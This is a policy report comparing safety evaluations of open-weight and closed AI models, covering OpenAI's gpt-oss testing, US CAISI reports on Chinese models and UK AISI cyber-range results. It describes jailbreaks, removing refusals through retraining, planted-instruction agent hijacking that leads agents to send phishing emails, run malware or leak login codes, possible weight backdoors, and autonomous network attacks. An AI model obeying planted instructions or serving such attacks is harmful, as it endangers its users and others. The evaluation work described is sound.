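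- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply a stronger technique, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, to every test. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, since it captures real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.
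- OpenAI also declined to measure how far an open model could fill the gaps where closed models refuse. It replied that closed models rarely refused its stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI's last reply is correct about the questions it had, but those questions were harmless stand-ins, which closed models hardly ever refuse. Someone who already has a closed model gains most from an open one on the requests that the closed model refuses, so the tests could not measure this part of the marginal risk.

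METR was least satisfied with the definition of High. It had asked which expert scores a model would have to beat, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" in which test results are one element. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them. The threshold matters because, in the table above, every model passes the multiple-choice test if the bar is 63% and fails if it is 80%. METR had paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 fell short of the expert baseline. The finding that models of this class were below High therefore rested heavily on one test, under criteria that outsiders could not see.

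METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says it removed one passage at OpenAI's request, but its conclusions did not change. The passage, which related to the unanswered question about thresholds, compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Such terms are standard for OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI says it offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

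This kind of methods review can catch a faulty test, weak elicitation or an unstated assumption, as this one did, but it cannot confirm that the reported scores are right or approve a danger threshold that the reviewers have not seen. OpenAI kept the final decision on the release, so the opinion article in Transformer is accurate in calling it "made without external oversight" if oversight means the power to stop a release. But that description leaves out the reviewers, whose advice changed both the training and the tests.

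### A baseline that rises

A hypothetical example shows why the same article called the comparison with existing models a "moving target". Five developers publish open models one after another, and each releases its model if it adds no more than 5 successes per 1,000 attempts at some harmful task.

| Best tool available | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added over the row above | Added over web search |
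|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | – | – |
| Model A | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 27 | 3 | 7 |
| Model C | 31 | 4 | 11 |
| Model D | 35 | 4 | 15 |
| Model E | 40 | 5 | 20 |

All five developers follow the rule, and successes still double. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because each difference is too small to detect and each developer can honestly report that its model was not distinguishable from the last one. Comparing Model E with web search would probably detect the rise, but no developer has a reason to do it.

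The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. At first the company mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI ran the new comparisons itself and found both models competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. Adding them was proper because attackers could use them too. But the two open releases made gpt-oss look like less of an advance without making it any safer.

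Defenders of the marginal test can reply that a developer controls only its own release. Once Model D is public, withholding Model E prevents at most 5 of the 40 successes, because attackers will use Model D instead, and everyone else loses any benefits Model E would have brought. This argument is right for a single decision in isolation, but it is weaker when developers watch each other, because each release then helps to justify the next.

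The usual remedy is to add a fixed ceiling to the marginal test. If nobody may publish a model that produces more than 30 successes, Model C fails however little it adds to Model B. OpenAI used both kinds of test, checking gpt-oss against the High threshold as well as against its rivals. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to a dangerous level even if no single release made a clear jump. The objection does not defeat OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, but it makes METR's complaint about the unpublished thresholds more serious, because an unpublished ceiling may move too without outsiders being able to tell.

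Even a public ceiling restrains only the developers who accept it. If one company withholds Model C and another publishes Model D, the first company has given up its release for little lasting benefit. The first company will then be tempted to argue that its own ceiling no longer protects anyone.

### Other open releases

Few developers seem to have accepted similar outside review. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

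In May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a wider survey for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. They argued that existing evaluation practice suits closed models but misses risks specific to open ones. They proposed four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4) and assessed the open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026 against them. Of 37 model families, one met all four criteria and most met none.

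These counts depend on criteria that the four researchers devised themselves. One of them, Stephen Casper, had also argued in 2025 against waiting for strong evidence before regulating. A demanding standard would explain why only one family met every criterion, but it explains less well why most families met none, which is the more worrying result. A low count mainly shows how seldom anyone has evaluated open models in ways that fit how people can use and alter them, not that the models are dangerous.

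Outside groups can partly fill the gap, because they do not need permission to test a published model. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a Next Web article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

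SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". That is a fair reading for people who use the models as released. For a skilled attacker, the refusals matter less than the estimate that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind, and that estimate is less certain for cyber capabilities. If Claude would not finish the test, there is no full Claude score from it to use in comparing hacking ability.

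Closed models' safeguards fail as well. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The companies can patch the vulnerabilities they know about, but so many successful attacks suggest that more remain.

OpenAI's choice to compare gpt-oss with a closed model whose refusals had been removed makes sense if attackers can easily jailbreak closed models. FAR.AI's results suggest they often can with Grok and Gemini. SaferAI's experience with Claude suggests that some closed models firmly resist direct requests, though it does not show how Claude would hold up against a determined jailbreaker. An open model's marginal risk may therefore depend a good deal on which closed model an attacker would otherwise use.

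### Copies that nobody controls

People have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, according to Transformer, and thousands of such versions of advanced open models are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No tester can examine them all, and outsiders can't examine versions that are kept private. Worst-case testing gets around this problem if the tester's own version shows the most that anyone can get out of the weights, because the other versions then don't need to be tested one by one.

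The estimate holds only if the tester tries as hard as the best attacker will. Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons to think they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had improved hacking results by letting a model delegate parts of a task to other agents. They also did not add the filtered biology texts back into the training data. The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because an attacker in 2027 can apply newer tools and training methods to the same gpt-oss weights.

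OpenAI's threat model also assumed that an attacker would pay for all the extra training alone. METR raised the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the new weights. An attacker with far less money could start from those weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case and METR's brief did not cover it, although building on other people's modified models is one of the main attractions of open weights.

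Anyone with enough computing power can at least retest gpt-oss with better methods, and OpenAI's published contract terms do not require its approval for results from publicly available versions. A worse result would correct the baseline against which other developers measure their next models.

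## The US institute's tests of Chinese open models

Anyone, including a rival government, can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the US institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published reports on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The institute ran the models itself and compared them with American ones, most of them closed, whereas NTIA had relied on public comments and other people's research in 2024. The institute's reports come close to a common test of open and closed models, but the institute belongs to one of the two rival governments.

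### The DeepSeek report

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. According to the summary, the evaluators tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 were closed models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight. The 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) included public ones and private ones that the institute had built with universities and other federal agencies.

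The evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, as Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains. The results therefore describe the downloadable model, without any filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app. In December 2025 CAISI published a table that includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
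|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
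| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, by more than 28 points on both cyber tests but by less than one point on general knowledge. Anthropic's Opus 4 lost to V3.1 on three tests, although Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* claims that OpenAI and Anthropic won every test. The American open model beat V3.1 on the two cyber tests and lost the other six.

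The security tests produced the widest gaps. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while doing a job for its user. Agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow these instructions. In simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. In one test, Ticong reports, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%.

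The institute also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That ratio can make the underlying rates seem higher than they were. In one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The jailbreak gap, by contrast, is very large in absolute terms too.

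CAISI explained what tests like these leave out most clearly in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It warned that the same model might behave differently behind a company's API, especially in tests of security and safeguards. It also described its jailbreak results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, since attackers can also remove the models' refusals. Both cautions apply equally to DeepSeek's models.

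### Bare weights against finished services

Whether the institute ran the models alike depends on what it was measuring. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives the most detail.

For the capability tests, the evaluators used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that filter questions and answers, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public does not have access to these versions. For the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the evaluators used the settings recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check their set-up. They also used Z.ai's suggested prompt for mathematics, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower.

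For the safeguard tests, the institute left the American models' system-level protections on, as they are for ordinary customers. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without such protections, because someone who downloads the weights starts without them. The comparison is realistic for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese download. But it is weak evidence of how well Chinese developers train their models to refuse, since some of the American advantage may come from system-level classifiers.

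Every American model in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests was closed and every Chinese one was open, so if the open models did worse, the cause might be the country of origin, the kind of release, or both. Testing an American open model such as gpt-oss in the same bare state would have helped to separate these explanations.

The institute's DeepSeek report included one American open model, gpt-oss, which some critics missed. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political "hit piece" and complained that the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. He was wrong about gpt-oss, but right that one American open model is a small sample. The report included no Llama or Mistral models. Hartford makes "uncensored" versions of open models, so he has a stake in the subject. He also asserted, without giving figures, that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak.

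NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models, 8%, without a separate result for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was one of four models counted equally in that average, it answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, and that only if the other three refused them all. Even 32% would be far below DeepSeek's 94%, so openness alone would not explain the gap. If the institute left gpt-oss out of the average, Hartford's objection stands.

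OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss included a version with its refusals removed. CAISI tested no such version of GLM-5.2, and its report describes no retraining to make the model more dangerous. The institute may therefore have understated what open models can do when misused, an error that would be unlikely if it were trying to exaggerate the Chinese threat.

### Politics and security in one report

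NIST's summary groups security weaknesses and censorship together as possible risks to American national security, but they are different problems. A criminal who hijacks an agent by planting instructions can harm its user without having any connection to China. A slanted answer about Chinese history may mislead a reader, but it doesn't make a computer easier to break into. A buyer might reasonably care about both problems, though a headline that DeepSeek poses "risks" doesn't specify which one the evidence supports.

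Officials claimed more than the tests showed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This was roughly true of GPT-5 in hacking tests, but not of gpt-oss in most of the other tests. He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which no benchmark can establish about foreign models in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, who hoped the report would win support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. In Hong Kong, South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) led with the finding that Chinese models lagged, then highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

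Hartford's best point is that using DeepSeek's app is different from running its weights. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, but a copy on a user's own computer need not send data anywhere. He notes that the institute reported no backdoor or spyware in the weights, and he accused the institute of blurring the two cases by counting downloads while warning about national security. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the security results came from tests of the downloaded weights, so they do apply to someone who runs the model at home.

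The lack of a known backdoor is also only modestly reassuring. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist argued that a developer could build in a backdoor that nobody has a good way of detecting, and that the Chinese state can exert control over Chinese companies. He thought the risk was unlikely to be acute while people used the models only as chatbots. His argument gives governments a reason to examine Chinese models, but it is not evidence that any particular model is compromised, and the difficulty of detecting backdoors applies to models from any country.

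The political test has the weakest claim to neutrality, because a US government body decided which statements counted as misleading Communist Party narratives. Hartford objected that it had not tested American models for American bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a more careful academic study, measured slant without assuming a correct answer. It put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed more from the rest in all ten categories, which broadly agrees with the institute's findings. But a copy of R1 hosted by AWS, Amazon's cloud service, showed no such divergence, and the researchers warned that using Chinese models for comparison could have produced different results.

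The AWS result indicates that hosting can change the answers, which complicates Ticong's inference that the slant must lie in DeepSeek's weights because the institute ran them locally. But the two studies used different measures and only some of the same models, so the academic result does not overturn the institute's.

The security findings have firmer outside support. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reports that outside researchers claimed in February 2025, months before the institute's report, that all their attempts to jailbreak DeepSeek had succeeded. Hartford did not dispute the weakness, which he attributed to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training. The report may have served American industrial policy, but its jailbreak figures could still be accurate.

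### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

Some results in the institute's later reports fit Lutnick's message less well. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only modestly better than V3.1 and behind the leading American models. In Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, about as many as R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic, so an American company using the model in English would have seen much less of this slant than the Chinese-language result suggests. The institute had enlarged its question set since September, so these percentages cannot be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

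The first report found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's, but the cost comparison has since shifted in DeepSeek's favor. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) found the model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that passed the institute's filters for similar performance and price.

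The V4 report also put a figure on how far Chinese models lag. The institute adapted a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

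The institute converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time. GPT-5, then about eight months old, performed at about V4's level, so the institute put V4's lag at eight months.

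DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 level with models only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, so both could have measured honestly. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, three of them in mathematics. It fell well behind on hacking puzzles, abstract reasoning and a private software test called PortBench. The institute's single ability score averages over these strengths and weaknesses, giving each of five fields equal weight. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics would see hardly any lag.

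The institute had two advantages over DeepSeek as a judge of V4. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made V4 look bad. It also kept some tests private, which stops a developer from training on the answers but also stops outsiders from reproducing the tests. Hartford had criticised private benchmarks for that reason. A body that neither the US nor the Chinese government controlled could hold such tests and let other evaluators check them, but these reports had no such arrangement.

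The GLM-5.2 report also makes it possible to estimate what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time by which closed models lead open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI found that its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and that it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on cyber tasks. The runway was about six months overall but only about four for hacking, where officials would probably want the most warning.

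The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed:

- It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even under public jailbreaks, but refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on a browser component.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, and much more often than the American ones.
- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it held out longer than other open models against attacks tailored to it.

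The first result helps explain why SaferAI, testing the same model, recorded no refusals of offensive hacking tasks. Whether a model refuses may depend more on how openly the user states a harmful aim than on what the task would accomplish. The hijacking result is a large improvement on DeepSeek's record from the previous year, and it is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are inherently insecure.

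In July 2026 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Moonshot was already offering the model as a service and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. This was a rare case of government testers reporting on an open model before its weights were released, although neither government could require a Chinese company to delay the release.

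In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. The institutes called the work preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what they could run, and their overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

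### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies publish much more about what their models can do than about how people might misuse them. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 compares the model with American ones on a range of benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI found no results from Z.ai on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards to compare with its own.

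Other Chinese groups have worked on the weaknesses. Huawei and Zhejiang University made a modified model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. If the developer's claim holds up, it illustrates the usual argument for open weights, that others can repair a model as well as strip its protections. But users would still have to choose the repaired version, and attackers could keep using the original.

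### A smaller institute, closer to the president

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The second change followed Trump's decision to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current duties, which include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' models, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helping "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. These duties give the institute an interest in how American and Chinese models compare, and Chinese developers would have little reason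 to accept it as a neutral judge. A tester can still do honest work under such instructions, and much of the GLM-5.2 report looks honest.

The institute also treats the two countries' developers differently. The Action Plan told it to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, and the public could read, for example, how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions. It tests American models under voluntary agreements. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of new agreements made with developers in 2026 to test upcoming models, or say what controls might follow a bad result. A group called TRAINS, with staff from several departments and security agencies, was to do the testing, and it had not named its benchmarks. (The wider federal review of new models, which leaves out open ones, is part of the dispute of summer 2026.)

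The institute's leadership was unstable. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and was removed within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was removed because the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. A past job at a company whose models the institute tests is a real conflict of interest, but people who know how to evaluate these models often come from such companies, and a director can disclose the connection and step aside from particular cases. If the reported reason is correct, the dismissal showed later directors that the White House could remove them for ties to a company it disliked.

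Burns's successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and the institute still had no permanent head in November. Although cybersecurity testing was one of its main jobs, the institute was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme that began in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government.

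The institute was also short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, and members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The page under the institute's newest name still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under news.

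Some of the institute's work continued through Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for governments and businesses. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the institute, which has 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could be used for either useful or harmful purposes. The project came from a research agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A Scale executive said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

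Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale said it aimed to measure uplift for novices, but the published figures cover the accuracy and caution of the models' answers. Measuring uplift would require comparing people working with and without a model.

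Scale keeps the questions private, and the benchmark could be used to test both open and closed models. The arrangement gives a small institute access to expertise it lacks, but also makes it partly dependent on a company with private customers. The Scale executive accepted that the government should analyse the results and make any policy decisions.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its report relied on two anonymous former officials and did not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Critics feared the administration might soften or alter findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

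The second view has some merit. However independent it is, a tester with $10 million to spend will have little influence if officials leave it out of major programmes. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, announced in October to coordinate federal policy, answers directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An institute with access to that group might get its warnings heard sooner. But if the institute publishes neither, an outsider cannot tell a finding that the White House ignored from one that it suppressed, and the reports had stopped before the new arrangement became public.

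Congress could give the institute money and standing without the informal reporting line. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make the institute a permanent unit of NIST. That would protect it from being abolished by the next administration. To protect its findings from the current administration, the law would also need terms on how directors can be removed and how results are published.

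## The UK institute's tests of open and closed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run open and closed models through the same simulated cyberattacks and published the comparison. It has less national stake in the result than the US institute, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. But it has no legal right to test closed models, and in September 2026 Anthropic released one without letting AISI test it first.

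### A government tester without powers

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its remit covered both open-source systems and those whose developers control access. In its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models, and these are mostly closed.

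DSIT says that by 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. The department planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

UK AISI gives away much of its software. Inspect, which it released in April 2024, is a framework for writing tests, running them on a model and scoring the answers. Later releases added dozens of ready-made tests, isolated environments for AI agents, and tools for reading the long records that agents produce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that safety non-profits around the world have adopted these tools. They also credit the institute with finding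 dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warn that its way of working is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill.

The events of September 2026 support that warning. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of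 any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly the release of open weights. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could not stop the US government from telling an American company to delay access. AISI could still have tested any open model whose weights were already online throughout the September dispute.

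### An attack in 32 steps

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which is a set of puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

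Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker must carry out dozens of steps in order across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. AISI gave it ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

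Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten.

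Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as three successes against six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Results on a different range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site, are better evidence that the newer version had improved. The April version never completed that range, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

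The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

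Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The April version got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt or stopped too early.

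AISI's shorter tests were also becoming too easy for the best models. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimated that each of these would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, success rates rose so high that AISI could no longer estimate the longest task the best models could handle. AISI said it was building harder ranges with active defences.

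### How far open models trail

In July 2026 the institute used the same kinds of test to measure how far open models were behind the frontier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were contenders for the best open model when they were released.

The researchers matched each open model with leading closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. They first used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The researchers then compared the models on the ranges.

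| Open model | Short tasks: closest closed model | Lag | "The Last Ones": closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of a 4-to-7-month lag for the two models describes GLM-5.2 well, and that model matters most for judging what attackers can get. But the figure understates V4-Pro's lag. The lower right-hand cell of the table shows that V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for hacking even when it was new.

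AISI gave the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also couldn't tell why the open models stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because the next step needed hacking skill it lacked or because it could not keep a long plan going. Better agent software might help with planning but would do less for a lack of skill.

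In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI did not publish those tests in the same detail, and each estimate rests on a few models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out by February 2026, before the large jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

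In a preliminary joint test with the US institute in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It completed one attack, three months after Mythos Preview's first. These results suggest a lag of about three to five months, depending on the measure. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the development of attacks, so refusals probably did not lower its score.

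The study tested only cyber ability, and AISI said it did not support conclusions about anything else. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that limit in its first sentence but not in its headline. The limit matters because the US institute's results put GLM-5.2 further behind overall than on cyber tasks. Readers cannot infer a lag in biology from either institute's cyber results.

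### What a like-for-like test needs

Each choice about what to hold equal in a comparison can favour open or closed models, so treating every model alike may not make the comparison fair.

| Choice | Makes open models look closer | Makes open models look further behind | AISI's July study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | A low token limit, which holds back the newest models most | Equal tokens, when the open model's tokens cost much less | Equal tokens |
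| Prompts and tools | Tuning them only for the open model | Using a set-up that suits closed models better | No special tuning for the open models |
| Safeguards | Leaving the closed model's filters on | Counting refusals that an attacker could remove | Repeated the few tasks that V4-Pro refused |
| Further training | Retraining only the open model | Testing the weights only as published | No retraining described |

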